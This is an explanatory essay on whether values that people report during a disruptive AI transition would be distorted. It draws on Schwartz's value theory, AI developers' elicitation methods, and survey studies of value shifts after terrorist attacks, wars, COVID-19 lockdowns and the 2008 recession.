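# Whether Human Values Elicited During a Disruptive AI Transition Would Be Distorted

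## What it means to elicit values, and why the moment might matter

Value elicitation means getting people to express what they care about, through a survey, a comparison between options or a deliberative assembly, so that someone can act on the answers. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) already use it to decide how their systems should behave. Some elicitation may happen during an AI transition, a period in which advanced AI quickly changes work, power and daily life. Some argue that frightened or newly unemployed people would then give answers that misrepresent their values. Nobody knows how long such a period would last or how severe it would be.

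Suppose that in a quiet year, a survey asks a woman who processes insurance claims to rank security against freedom. She puts freedom first because she would rather run her own life and accept the risks. Two years later, her employer replaces her with an AI system. A month after that, she takes the same survey and puts security first. Meanwhile, her regional government is designing an AI system to help run public services in line with residents' values. The designers have both of her answers and can follow only one. They can't tell from the answers alone whether losing her job taught her how exposed she had been all along, or whether she is scared and will return to her old answer once she finds work.

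### Values, preferences and attitudes

*Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* (Vecchione, 2022) describes basic values as enduring beliefs about desirable goals that serve as guiding principles in life. A preference is narrower because it ranks particular options, for example a salaried post above freelance work. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a party, a technology or a policy. Values help to explain both preferences and attitudes. They predict how people vote and what they think of immigration, according to *Changes in Young Europeans’ Values During the Global Financial Crisis* (Sortheix, Parker and colleagues, 2019).

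The distinction matters for the claims worker because her preferences could change while her values stayed the same. Before she was dismissed, she might have chosen freelance work over a salary. Afterwards, with rent due, she might choose the salary. She could make both choices while caring just as much about security each time, because freelancing had become riskier for her. If a procedure recorded only her choices, the change in her circumstances would look like a change in her values.

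Asking people why they want something sometimes reveals the value behind the preference. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an AI interviewer talk to 80,508 of its users in 159 countries. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes people who first asked for more productivity but named other goals when the interviewer asked what that would make possible. In one example, the answer moved from automating e-mail to having more time with family.

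### Schwartz's circle and the questionnaire behind it

Much of the research on values in crises uses the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), he derives basic values from three requirements of human survival: individuals' biological needs, coordination with other people, and the welfare of groups. Every society has to meet these requirements, so he expects people everywhere to recognise the values. The original theory has ten values in four categories.

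| Group | Basic values | What they aim at |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, often hedonism | Independent thought and action, novelty, pleasure |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare of all people and nature; the welfare of those close to us |
| Conservation | Tradition, conformity, security | Respect for custom, restraint, safety and stability |
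| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Control over people and resources, personal success |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. One action can serve two neighbouring values, but pursuing a value gets in the way of those on the opposite side. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and the claims worker's choice between freedom and security is an example of that conflict. The circle is a continuum that researchers can divide as finely as they need, and a later version of the theory divides it into nineteen values. Schwartz also distinguishes values that express growth, such as self-direction, from values that express self-protection, such as security. The theory therefore predicts that threat will strengthen the protective values and weaken their opposites.

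Researchers usually elicit values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", without ever being asked to name their values. One security item describes a woman who wants a strong state and a government that protects her against all threats. A hedonism item describes someone who thinks it is important to have a good time. The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version, which takes most people two to five minutes.

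Researchers then usually centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating across all items from their rating of each value. Some people mark almost every portrait as like them and others hardly any, so the raw scores would make the first group look keener on everything. Schwartz also argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure how much each value matters relative to the rest (quoted in Borg and Bardi, 2016, *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*).

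Suppose the claims worker rates self-direction 5 and security 4.5 in the quiet year, and all her answers average 4. Subtracting that average gives centred scores of 1 for self-direction and 0.5 for security. After the dismissal she still rates self-direction 5, but her security rating rises to 5.5 and her overall average to 4.5. Her centred scores are now 0.5 for self-direction and 1 for security, so she appears to value self-direction less than before, even though she gave it the same rating.

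Centring is partly meant to do this, since she does now put security ahead. But it also creates some of the opposition between values arithmetically, because deviations from a person's own average must cancel out, so a rise in one value forces a fall elsewhere. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis in which the correlation between agreeableness and power values was −0.57 with centred scores and −0.25 with raw ones. They also object to treating the average as noise. A person who rates every value low may be less guided by values, and if losing a job made someone care less about everything, centring would erase that change.

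The questionnaire has two other limitations in the claims worker's case. It sets no context because Schwartz means basic values to hold across situations, though he accepts that priorities in a given situation can vary around the general ones. Her second answer might therefore reflect a changed value, or it might reflect what a month without wages makes urgent. The short version also measures any one person imprecisely. It has two items for most values, and in the European data that Sortheix and colleagues used, the internal consistency of the scores (how closely answers to the items for one value correlate, with 1 as the maximum) averaged 0.53 and fell to 0.26 for tradition. They expected low figures because each value is broad. Averages over thousands of people can still be informative, but a difference between two of her own scores is much weaker evidence that she has changed. The revised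 questionnaire, with 57 items, is more reliable. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, report that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

### How AI developers ask

Developers rarely use anything like this questionnaire. Their most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer collects a large number of these choices, trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) lists what a paired comparison leaves out: why the person chose, how strongly they preferred their choice, whether it expressed a personal taste or a view of the public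 good, and anything they wanted that neither answer offered. The method treats a deep moral commitment the same as a passing liking for short sentences.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 open-ended responses from PRISM, an existing dataset in which English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Respondents who mentioned truthfulness wanted different things from it, including sourced claims, expert opinion and unpopular views. The answers may also depend on when people were asked, because they were given quickly. The median respondent spent 13 minutes on a survey of about twenty questions, and the average answer ran to 40 words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore treat the answers as "top of mind" and think recent media coverage likely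 influenced them. If ordinary news can influence answers, a month of layoffs in the respondent's own town presumably can too.

Companies also consult the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic trained a small model on principles drawn from public input and compared it with one trained on principles the company had written. The public's statements included one putting the common good above individual rights and another putting individual liberty above collective welfare, a conflict close to the claims worker's dilemma.

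OpenAI ran its own consultation two years later. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a series of prompts and explained their rankings. The company compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found agreement about 80% of the time. It adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested and rejected others. The disagreements clustered around political, sexual and graphic content and criticism of pseudoscience, where the issue is how much a system should permit. A public that had moved from openness towards conservation might well answer differently on these topics. OpenAI concedes that its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time.

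The consultations of 2026 vary more in form. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans conducted in November and December 2025. It mostly measured attitudes. Of those surveyed, 64% worried about job loss from AI, and 71% wanted government to have a role in developing and regulating it. The company plans to repeat the survey, using late 2025 as its baseline. That baseline is useful, but the level of concern about jobs shows that the public was not especially calm even then. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes dialogues with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these dialogues may inform Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues,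 2026) states that it plays a crucial part in training and directly shapes how the model behaves.

Most of what psychologists know about values under threat comes from questionnaires about life in general, while developers collect rankings of chatbot answers and opinions about AI. The psychological findings may therefore not predict how the data developers collect would change. For example, a person could move a long way towards security on Schwartz's circle and still pick the same chatbot answer as before.

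### The argument in four premises

Laid out in full, the case against trusting values elicited during an AI transition runs as follows.

1. The transition will bring threat and rapid change to many people's lives.
2. Threat and rapid change shift the values that people express.
3. The shift is a distortion: it opens a gap between the values people express and those that properly count as theirs.
4. The values elicited in that period acquire lasting force, because AI systems or institutions go on following them.

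If all four hold, AI systems or institutions will go on misrepresenting people long after the disruption has passed. Each premise can fail separately.

The transition might be slow, or governments might cushion it well enough that few people feel threatened. Threat might also change values too little to support the argument. Sortheix and colleagues found that young Europeans valued security more and self-direction less after the 2008 financial crisis. Vecchione found no average change among 187 Italians between a lull in the pandemic and its second peak, although conservation values were more likely to rise among those whose income had fallen. A shift that is detectable in a sample of tens of thousands may still be too small to change anything an AI system would do.

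Even a large shift in values isn't necessarily a distortion. A layoff, for example, can give someone a good reason to change their mind, so the third premise needs a standard for telling distorted values from values that have merely changed. Surveys can track what people say before, during and after a crisis, but choosing the standard is a philosophical matter.

### Lock-in, and why the date of the answer counts

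The premise that elicited values will have lasting force depends on how hard they will be to revise. Lock-in, in which values or institutions become very hard to change, comes in degrees and can happen without anyone intending it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point to social media: by the time it was clear that content moderation and ranking embodied value judgments, network effects had made the platforms inescapable. AI could lock in values in a similar way if public services and businesses came to depend on systems trained to one set of values. Less visibly, people who consulted such systems every day could gradually adopt the values built into them, and a later survey would then seem to confirm the original answers.

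Without lock-in, the date of a survey matters little. Suppose the designers in the claims worker's region ask again every two years. If fear produced her second answer, the system follows it for only two years, and the damage is limited to what happens in that time. If they ask once and build the answer in permanently, what she said in one month overrides what she would say in any other, and it also binds people who were too young to take part. An answer from a quiet year would bind them just as tightly, so lock-in raises the stakes of asking at any time. It makes a crisis a particularly bad time to ask only if the claim about distortion is also true.

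Current rules for AI behaviour are far from permanent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec an evolving document, usually written to describe behaviour no more than three months ahead, and reports many changes in response to public feedback. The raw answers may last longer than the rules. OpenAI released the data from its 2025 consultation to other researchers, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used answers from an existing dataset for their 2026 study. Such reuse means that opinions can be used well after people gave them, though it does not amount to lock-in.

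The premise that elicited values will have lasting force is also the one people can most easily make false on purpose. Some philosophers would put off irreversible decisions until humanity has had a long time to reflect. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a more modest scheme. A randomly selected council of 100 American citizens would choose three constitutions for AI models, and companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to adopt one of them. Each choice would stand for two years, after which a new council could keep, amend or replace it. A council that met during a wave of layoffs might choose badly, but the next one could undo the choice if it still had the power to do so.

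## What sudden threats do to the values people report

The second of the four premises is the easiest to test. If threat shifts the values people express, surveys from before and after a terrorist attack, a war or an epidemic should show it. Psychologists have run such surveys in countries from Finland to Australia. Most of the surveys found some shift, but not always in the same values. The average shift is small where the published figures allow it to be calculated.

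### How a threat could change a value

Values usually resist change. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, treat a value as a schema, a mental structure through which a person interprets events. People remember what fits their schemas and forget or reinterpret much of what doesn't. They also seldom think deeply about their values, so they seldom find a reason to revise them. Something in their surroundings has to start the change, and can do so by two routes.

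The automatic route begins when a cue brings a value to mind without the person noticing. For example, Chinese participants who answered a values questionnaire in English gave more weight to individualistic values than those who answered in Chinese. Sirens or a nightly count of deaths could presumably lead people to give more weight to security in the same way. The effortful route begins when an event leads a person to question a value, and after thinking it over they may decide that it matters more or less than they had assumed. People can resist this kind of change because they notice it happening. The claims worker's values could change by either route. Unpaid bills might keep security on her mind all day, or she might think it over and conclude that she had always underrated it.

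Bardi and Goodwin expect a single event to cause only a temporary shift, whichever route it takes. Once the cue has gone, the person returns to the old schema. For the change to last, the cue or challenge usually has to recur in the same direction, as it does for an emigrant who hears a new language every day. Occasionally one event is enough, if the person thinks hard about it and connects it with many parts of life.

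An epidemic, unlike a bombing, can stay in the news daily for months. Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch (2024), in *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe a study by van de Poel and colleagues that traced values in news articles from six countries. In the first months of the pandemic, safety and health came up more often than before, while democracy, privacy and socio-economic equality came up less often. This shift later reversed.

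Adaptation to new conditions can work through both routes. People tend to care less about values they can no longer pursue and more about those their surroundings reward. Bardi and Goodwin make an exception for security, which people value more when they lack it because it rests on a basic need. In a lockdown, then, people should value pleasure and excitement less and security more, even though all three are in short supply. Behaviour may also change values. A person who has followed the rules for a month may conclude that rules must matter to her.

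Bardi and Goodwin cite a two-year study of the Australian public in which people who had gone through more life-changing events showed more change in their values. Age was more weakly linked to value change, and that link was only marginally significant. This suggests that a crisis would not change only young people's values.

### Terrorist attacks and wars

*Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident* (Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova, 2006) provides the quickest measurement. It compared matched groups of Finnish school pupils, 419 in all, from before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pupils who answered the day after the attacks rated security higher than the earlier group had, but in the next two groups security fell back towards its old level. Stimulation was lower after the attacks. A second comparison, of 222 university students, also found higher security values after the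 attacks, with a later group closer to the original level. According to Hannes and colleagues, the return took between eleven days and five months. None of these young people was in danger, so news of a threat on another continent seems to have been enough to change the values they reported.

Matched groups are a weaker design than a panel, in which the same people answer each time, because the groups may have differed before anything happened. The Finnish groups were also small, with roughly 105 pupils each if the four were about equal in size. A shift as small as the one later found in Poland would have reached statistical significance in such groups only about one time in five. Either the Finnish pupils' values shifted more than the Poles' did, or the result was partly due to chance.

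Americans' answers changed in a different way after the same attacks. *Character strengths before and after September 11* (2003) used 4,817 people's responses to an online questionnaire about positive traits. Those who took it in the two months after the attacks scored higher on gratitude, hope, kindness, leadership, love, spirituality and teamwork than those who had taken it before. Ten months after the attacks, scores were still higher, but by less. These strengths are not Schwartz's values, but kindness and love are close to benevolence. The before and after groups were different people, all of whom had chosen to visit the site. The attacks may have made Americans kinder, or they may have made people who already felt grateful and close to others more likely to look for such a questionnaire.

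*Early adolescents' value development at war time* (Daniel, Fortuna and colleagues, 2013) followed 39 Israeli children whose home town was bombed in the 2006 war with Lebanon, measuring their values four times during and after the war. Tradition, power and security became more important to them, while benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism became less important. Schwartz's theory predicts most of this pattern, since it links tradition, power and security to anxiety. But the sample was very small and came from one town, and the study first measured the children at the start of the war, so it has no measure of their values from before the threat.

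*Value changes during war* had a true baseline and a much larger panel: it surveyed 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 several weeks before Hamas's attack of October 2023 and again eight months later. Achievement and self-direction of action (the freedom to decide for oneself what to do) had become less important to them. The eight-month gap rules out a reaction of the first few days, but the war in Gaza was still going on, so the second survey could not show whether the shift would last.

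### Australia and Poland in the first months of COVID-19

Psychologists collected far more data during the pandemic. The best record comes from Australia, where researchers had already surveyed people's values in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2022) report in *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* that all four of Schwartz's groups of values were stable over those years. They surveyed 2,321 people in April 2020 and 1,442 in November and December. By April, conservation values had risen and openness-to-change values had fallen, but the fall in openness had reversed by the end of the year. Self-transcendence values held steady at first and then declined.

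In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers say that conservation values had still not fallen back to their earlier level by late 2020, although the virus had spread little in Australia. They suggest that social distancing may have kept these values elevated. If so, the response to a threat can go on shifting people's values after the threat has eased.

The Polish study is smaller, but it published enough figures to work through. In *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland*, Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,161 adults in June 2019, nine months before the first lockdown. Of these, 215 gave usable answers to two further surveys, two and four weeks into the lockdown. By the two-week survey, Poland had recorded only 22 deaths. But the news was full of reports about Italy, where almost 11,000 people had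 died, and 62% of Poles said in a national poll that they were scared of catching the virus.

The participants rated portraits for all nineteen values of Schwartz's later theory on the six-point scale. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they had felt positive and negative emotions over the previous two weeks. The table gives some of the averages. Its last two columns are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, so dividing a change by it compares the change with the ordinary differences between people.

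| Measure | June 2019 | Two weeks into lockdown | Four weeks into lockdown | Change by week two, in standard deviations | Change by week two, in points, compared with the average of all nineteen values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.89 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Self-direction of thought | 4.84 | 5.02 | 5.05 | +0.25 | +0.11 |
| Conformity to rules | 4.38 | 4.55 | 4.53 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
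| Tradition | 4.22 | 4.20 | 4.22 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Hedonism | 4.21 | 4.09 | 4.04 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Negative emotion | 2.00 | 2.55 | 2.46 | +0.76 | not applicable |

The value participants placed on personal security rose by 0.11 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations (the standard deviation in 2019 was 0.75). Their negative emotion rose by 0.55 points, or about 0.76 standard deviations (the standard deviation was 0.72), which is about five times as large a shift. Participants were very worried about their health, rating their concern at 8.2 out of 10, yet they described what mattered to them in nearly the same terms as nine months earlier.

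Security then fell to 4.89 while recorded infections in Poland more than tripled, from 1,864 to 6,674. Bojanowska and colleagues suggest that values shift and then recover as people get used to a new situation, but the statistics do not clearly show a recovery. The score at four weeks did not differ significantly from either the score before the lockdown or the peak. The earlier rise only just reached significance, and the study ran the same test on nineteen values, so about one would be expected to reach significance by chance even if nothing had changed.

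Self-direction of thought rose more than security did, and it kept rising. This is the firmest result in the table, and the theory did not predict it. Self-direction of thought belongs to openness to change, which is opposite security on Schwartz's circle.

### Why a small shift can still decide something

A shift of 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to notice in any one person, but it can still change a collective decision that depends on how many people fall on either side of a threshold.

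Suppose the designers in the claims worker's region score every resident on security and build the system to put security first if more than half score above a set threshold. Suppose also that the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In the quiet year, 48% of residents score above the threshold, so it lies 0.05 standard deviations above the average. Then a crisis raises everyone's score by 0.15 standard deviations. The threshold now lies 0.10 standard deviations below the new average, and 54% of residents score above it. The system would now put security first, although hardly anyone would notice a difference in themselves or their neighbours.

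The effect is this large only because the line falls near the middle of the distribution, where many residents score. If 10% of residents had scored above it in the quiet year, the same shift would have raised that to about 13%, and the decision would not have changed. If designers instead fed the average score into their system, and let small changes in the score make small changes in its behaviour, they would see an increase of 0.11 points on a six-point scale. Sampling error alone can easily make two separate surveys of 1,000 people each differ by four percentage points, so a single survey in a crisis would barely reveal a shift of six.

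By the fourth week of the Polish lockdown, the importance people placed on security was only 0.05 standard deviations above its earlier level. A shift of that size would raise a 48% share to 50%, so whether the majority changed would depend on which two weeks the designers chose for eliciting values.

### Why the pandemic studies disagree

Openness values fell in Australia, but self-direction, which is one of them, rose in Poland. Fifteen of Schwartz's nineteen values had risen in Poland by the second week, whereas all four of his broader value groups fell in Slovenia.

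*How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19* (Potocan and Nedelko, 2023) surveyed 85 business students in Slovenia in January 2020, in April during the lockdown, and again around the start of June. The students rated each value from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). During the lockdown, openness to change fell from 4.42 to 3.53 and self-enhancement from 4.10 to 3.30. Conservation, which ought to have risen, fell from 4.23 to 3.58. Self-transcendence fell from 4.64 to 4.40, not a statistically significant change. By June, all four were near or above their January levels.

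Part of the conflict may come from how people use the scale. Centring the scores, which means subtracting each person's average rating, would correct for this, but neither the Polish nor the Slovenian paper describes doing it. The published means allow a rough correction. The average of all nineteen Polish scores rose from 4.34 to 4.41 in the first two weeks. Relative to that average, personal security rose only 0.04 points, about a third of its raw rise, and hedonism fell more than it did in the raw scores. Self-direction of thought still rose by 0.11.

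The same correction changes the Slovenian results more. The average across all values fell by about 0.6 points in lockdown, and conservation fell by about as much, so its relative importance hardly changed. Its rank rose from third to second, just above openness. Relative to the average, openness fell, as it did in Australia, and self-transcendence rose. The correction therefore removes the strangest result, the fall in conservation during a lockdown, but doesn't produce the rise that the theory predicts.

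The scale may not explain the whole Slovenian drop, though. Borg and Bardi's objection to centring applies here, since students shut in their rooms with their plans suspended may really have cared less about everything for a few weeks. The figures can't show whether they did, particularly since the researchers kept the answers anonymous and could not follow any one student from survey to survey.

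The Australian study avoided this problem. According to Vecchione, it used a best–worst survey, in which respondents pick the most and least important items from short lists and so can't rate everything higher at once. Of the studies here that compare answers from before and during the pandemic, it is the most convincing on whether conservation gained at the expense of other values.

The remaining disagreement between the Australian and Polish results shrinks when the components of openness are considered separately. In Poland, people gave more importance to thinking for themselves and less to pleasure, while their ratings of stimulation and self-direction of action barely changed. The average Polish openness score, measured relative to all nineteen values, fell by about 0.03 points at two weeks and had almost recovered at four. The Australian scores also fell and recovered, though over months.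 By late 2020 the Australians too were giving more weight to independence and intellectual pursuits and still less to enjoyment. Adaptation explains much of this, since people in lockdown could read and argue at home but couldn't go to concerts.

German students fit this explanation only in part. Hannes and colleagues collected answers from 1,328 students at a university in Aachen, a different group each January from 2019 to 2022. As part of a course, each student used a software tool to work through a real career decision and rated twelve values on a scale from 0 to 80. Between January 2020 and the lockdown of January 2021, intellectual fulfilment rose from 2.4 points above the student's own average to 5.3, much as adaptation would predict. Freedom and independence also rose, from 4.3 to 6.4, although the lockdown had taken much of both away. By Bardi and Goodwin's reasoning, the students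 should have learned to want freedom less. They seem to have wanted it more once they had lost it, as other people do with safety.

If that holds more widely, a threat doesn't always push people towards order. Its effect may depend on whether people feel the danger or the resulting restrictions more strongly. The Israelis of 2023 were living through a war and gave less weight to deciding for themselves what to do. The German students had little to fear for their finances, and on average they reported only slightly worse health. But they had lost their social life, which they rated at 0.8 on a scale where 3 meant no change and 0 meant much worse.

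The findings on care for others also conflict, and no correction reconciles them. Kindness rose among Americans after September 2001, and benevolence and universalism rose among Poles in the second week of lockdown. Benevolence and universalism fell among the Israeli children who were bombed. The Australian decline in self-transcendence appeared only after months, which suggests that solidarity rises early and then fades, but the American scores were still raised after ten months. German students gave less weight to family and partners in the second lockdown, by about a third of a standard deviation. Hannes and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that students who had moved back in with their parents were getting more family contact than they needed. The same students gave more weight to the environment, a universalism value, but that rise had disappeared a year later. These studies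 therefore provide no consistent evidence on whether people in a crisis would ask an AI system to be more generous towards strangers.

### Worry, money and the people behind the average

An average shift of 0.15 standard deviations could come from everyone moving by 0.15, or from a quarter of people moving by 0.6 while the rest stay where they are. Either way, about 54% of residents would be above the designers' line, provided that the quarter started out with the same distribution of answers as everyone else. In the second case, though, most people would be giving the same answers as before, and a minority would have changed a good deal.

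The Australian study points towards the second picture. Values shifted more among people who worried about the pandemic, and Daniel and Bardi's team propose worry itself as a mechanism of change. A worried person thinks about danger many times a day, so worry could supply the repetition that Bardi and Goodwin's account requires. But the researchers asked about worry only in the two pandemic surveys, so they could not establish whether worry changed people's values or whether people who were already coming to value safety more began to worry more.

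Vecchione found a similar divide in Italy, where lost income was linked to rising conservation values. The finding rests on 44 people whose household finances had worsened since the pandemic began, compared with 143 whose finances had not. The standardised effect was 0.18 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.35), so it might be very slight or fairly substantial. Of all the results, this one bears most closely on the claims worker, because it concerns people whose income had suffered.

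Vecchione also found signs that the change went beyond people's questionnaire answers. People whose conservation values had risen between July and November 2020 reported more behaviour that expresses such values, such as taking precautions against illness. However, the study measured behaviour only in November, and many of the precautions people took that autumn were compulsory. Some people may have acted first and adjusted their values afterwards, which would be consistent with Bardi and Goodwin's remarks on behaviour.

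A French study by Bonetto and colleagues, which Vecchione describes, suggests that people can distinguish their usual values from those they consider important in an emergency. During the first lockdown, the same respondents completed the questionnaire twice, once for life in general and once for the outbreak. They rated conservation values as more important for the outbreak than for life in general, and self-enhancement and openness as less important. Respondents may have inferred from the wording that their answers should differ. Still, if a questionnaire doesn't specify which values to report, some people may give their usual values and others their emergency values.

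Personal misfortune made almost no difference to the values people reported in Russia. In *Shifts in Emancipative Values during Times of Crises*, Korsunava, Sokolov and Welzel surveyed Russians three times between June 2020 and December 2021. They measured emancipative values, which concern freedom of choice and equality of opportunity, by asking whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable and whether men and women should have equal standing in work, politics and education. The averages hardly moved, and only about 2% of the 737 people who answered all three surveys changed considerably. Illness in the family, the loss of a job or business, and anxiety about health had no effect on their views on divorce, abortion and homosexuality.

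These questions are closer to attitudes than to Schwartz's broad values, which makes the result more relevant to AI developers, who also ask about specific and contested matters. But people may have settled their opinions on abortion long before any epidemic. The first Russian survey took place in June 2020, months into the pandemic, so it would have missed any initial jump. Vecchione's study, which began in July, has the same gap.

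### Who dropped out, and what caused the shifts

Panel studies lose participants, and a crisis may affect who drops out. Only 19% of the original Polish sample is in the final analysis, and those who remained were on average almost ten years older than the original sample. The second Australian survey of 2020 had 38% fewer respondents than the first. In Russia fewer than half of the original 1,527 participants completed all three surveys, and women, younger people and the less educated were more likely to leave. These studies underestimate the shift in values if the people hit hardest by a crisis have the least time for questionnaires, but overestimate it if frightened people are the most eager to be heard. Vecchione checked part of this and found that participants who gave incomplete data had started with much the same values as the rest.

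The cause of the shifts that did occur is also unclear. Bojanowska and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effects of fear for health from those of economic threat, changed working patterns or isolation. This makes their findings harder to apply to a different kind of crisis, in which people could lose their work but still see their friends.

Laboratory experiments could in principle isolate the effect of threat. In many such experiments, psychologists asked some participants to think about their own death, then tested whether they defended their culture's beliefs more strongly than a control group did. Many Labs 4, a multi-laboratory project, repeated a classic experiment of this kind and could not reproduce the effect under any of its conditions. One failed replication doesn't refute a whole literature, but it is a reason not to rely on these experiments where the field studies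 are weak. The priming experiments that Bardi and Goodwin cite compared separate groups of people, so they could not measure change in any one person's values.

How long the shifts last is uncertain because most of the studies stopped while the crisis was still going on. The Finnish pupils' rise in security faded within months, as we would expect after a single event on Bardi and Goodwin's account. In Germany most of the changes had shrunk or disappeared by January 2022, but freedom and independence had risen further, to 7.0. Hannes and colleagues decline to call this a long-term effect because the pandemic was not yet over. The same caution applies to the Australians' conservation values. Both may have faded once life returned to normal, or two years of repeated cues may have been enough to make them last.

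## What economic shocks and technological change do to values over years

If repetition makes a change in values last, as Bardi and Goodwin think, a slump lasting years should change values more durably than a bombing or a lockdown. Economic crises are also closer to the claims worker's situation, because people lose income and prospects while the rest of their daily life goes on.

### What is scarce, and what people learn when young

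The best-known theory of how prosperity changes values comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. Reeskens and Vandecasteele (2021), in *The Impact of the Great Recession on Values, Attitudes and Well-Being*, trace it to two hypotheses. Under the scarcity hypothesis, people value what is scarce, so in a downturn they give more weight to material security and less to autonomy and self-expression. Under the socialisation hypothesis, the conditions of a person's youth have a lasting effect on their values. Inglehart therefore expected values in rich societies to change slowly, as generations that grew up in comfort replaced generations that had not.

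The hypotheses differ on how long the effects of a recession last. Suppose the claims worker is 45 and has a 19-year-old son who can't find a first job. If only scarcity matters, both will go back to putting freedom first once they have work. If conditions in youth have a lasting effect on values, the son may still put security first at 40. The designers in her region could wait for the mother to return to her earlier answer, but they couldn't do the same for the son because he hadn't settled on one.

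### Young Europeans after 2008

Sortheix and colleagues looked for such effects after the global financial crisis. They analysed the answers of 54,931 people aged 16 to 35 in seven rounds of the European Social Survey, held every two years from 2002 to 2014, using only the 16 countries that took part in every round. They counted the rounds from 2010 onwards as after the crisis. The 2008 round took place late in the year, when unemployment was starting to rise, but they counted it as before the crisis because they expected values to respond with a delay.

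They predicted that young people would give more weight to the self-protective values, including power and achievement, and less to most of the growth values. They expected benevolence, a growth value, to rise because people in trouble turn to family and friends. It rose by 0.245 standard deviations, more than twice the change in any other value. Tradition rose by 0.080 and security by 0.057, while the rise in conformity, 0.030, was only marginally significant. Self-direction fell by 0.100, hedonism by 0.079 and stimulation by 0.064. Universalism didn't change, and power and achievement didn't rise.

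If scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of young people after the crisis scored above the old midpoint on benevolence, but only 52% did on security. The Polish lockdown provides a rough comparison. Poles' rating of personal security rose by about 0.05 standard deviations in two weeks, measured relative to the average of all values, as in Sortheix and colleagues' data. Years of economic trouble seem to have moved young Europeans no further towards security than that.

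The crisis also may not have caused these shifts, because smartphones and social media were spreading in the same years. Sortheix and colleagues tried to allow for other trends by giving each survey round its own term in their main model. As printed, that model can't separate the crisis from the rounds, because the crisis variable (1 in the last three rounds, 0 in the others) equals the sum of the terms for those three rounds. Statistical software usually drops one of the redundant terms, and the "crisis effect" then compares a single late round with 2002. A second version of the model avoids this problem by treating differences between rounds as random variation, and the researchers interpret only results that hold in both versions. The differences between earlier and later answers are therefore fairly credible, but the crisis is only one possible explanation for them.

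The survey also questions different people each time. Each round draws a fresh representative sample, so unlike a panel, it doesn't depend on keeping the people whom the crisis hit hardest. The survey can show that the average young European of 2014 answered differently from the average young European of 2002, but not that any individual changed. Only people aged 16 to 23 in 2002 were eligible for both samples. The average importance of security could have risen because people changed their minds or because those who had since become old enough for the survey had always cared more about it. The average would also stay the same if half of the unemployed moved towards security and half moved equally far away from it.

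### Evidence that values hardly moved

Other researchers used the same survey and found much less change. *Does contextual change affect basic human values?* (Tormos, Vauclair and Dobewall, 2017) compared adults of all ages in 32 European countries over six survey rounds. It found that values were highly stable on Schwartz's two broad dimensions, openness versus conservation and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence.

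Sortheix and colleagues suggest that they found more change because young people's values are easier to change and because broad dimensions can hide movements in single values. The second reason could explain the result for benevolence, since a self-transcendence score averages it with universalism, which did not change. But it doesn't explain the results for openness and conservation. All three openness values fell and all three conservation values rose, if only slightly, so averaging would not have hidden the changes. The difference there more likely comes from the age of the respondents, or from shifts so small that some methods miss them.

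In *Hard times and European youth* (2017), published four years before their study of all working ages, Reeskens and Vandecasteele asked whether young people's values changed more where the crisis hit harder. They followed the cohort aged 15 to 24 in 2008 through the survey rounds up to 2014. Each round included different people, so they grouped respondents by country, gender and parents' education, and treated each group's averages as if they were one person's answers over time.

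When unemployment rose in a group, none of its values changed significantly, but its trust in politics, satisfaction with the economy and well-being all fell. A rise of ten percentage points in a group's unemployment would lower its satisfaction with the economy by an estimated half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. A ten-point rise in national youth unemployment raised self-transcendence, and lowered self-enhancement and hedonism, by only 0.04 or 0.05 points on a six-point scale. Among 4,717 people aged 15 to 24 who answered in 2010, those who had recently lived on less, drawn on savings or cut back on spending cared slightly more about other people's welfare. On the other broad values, they did not differ significantly from the rest.

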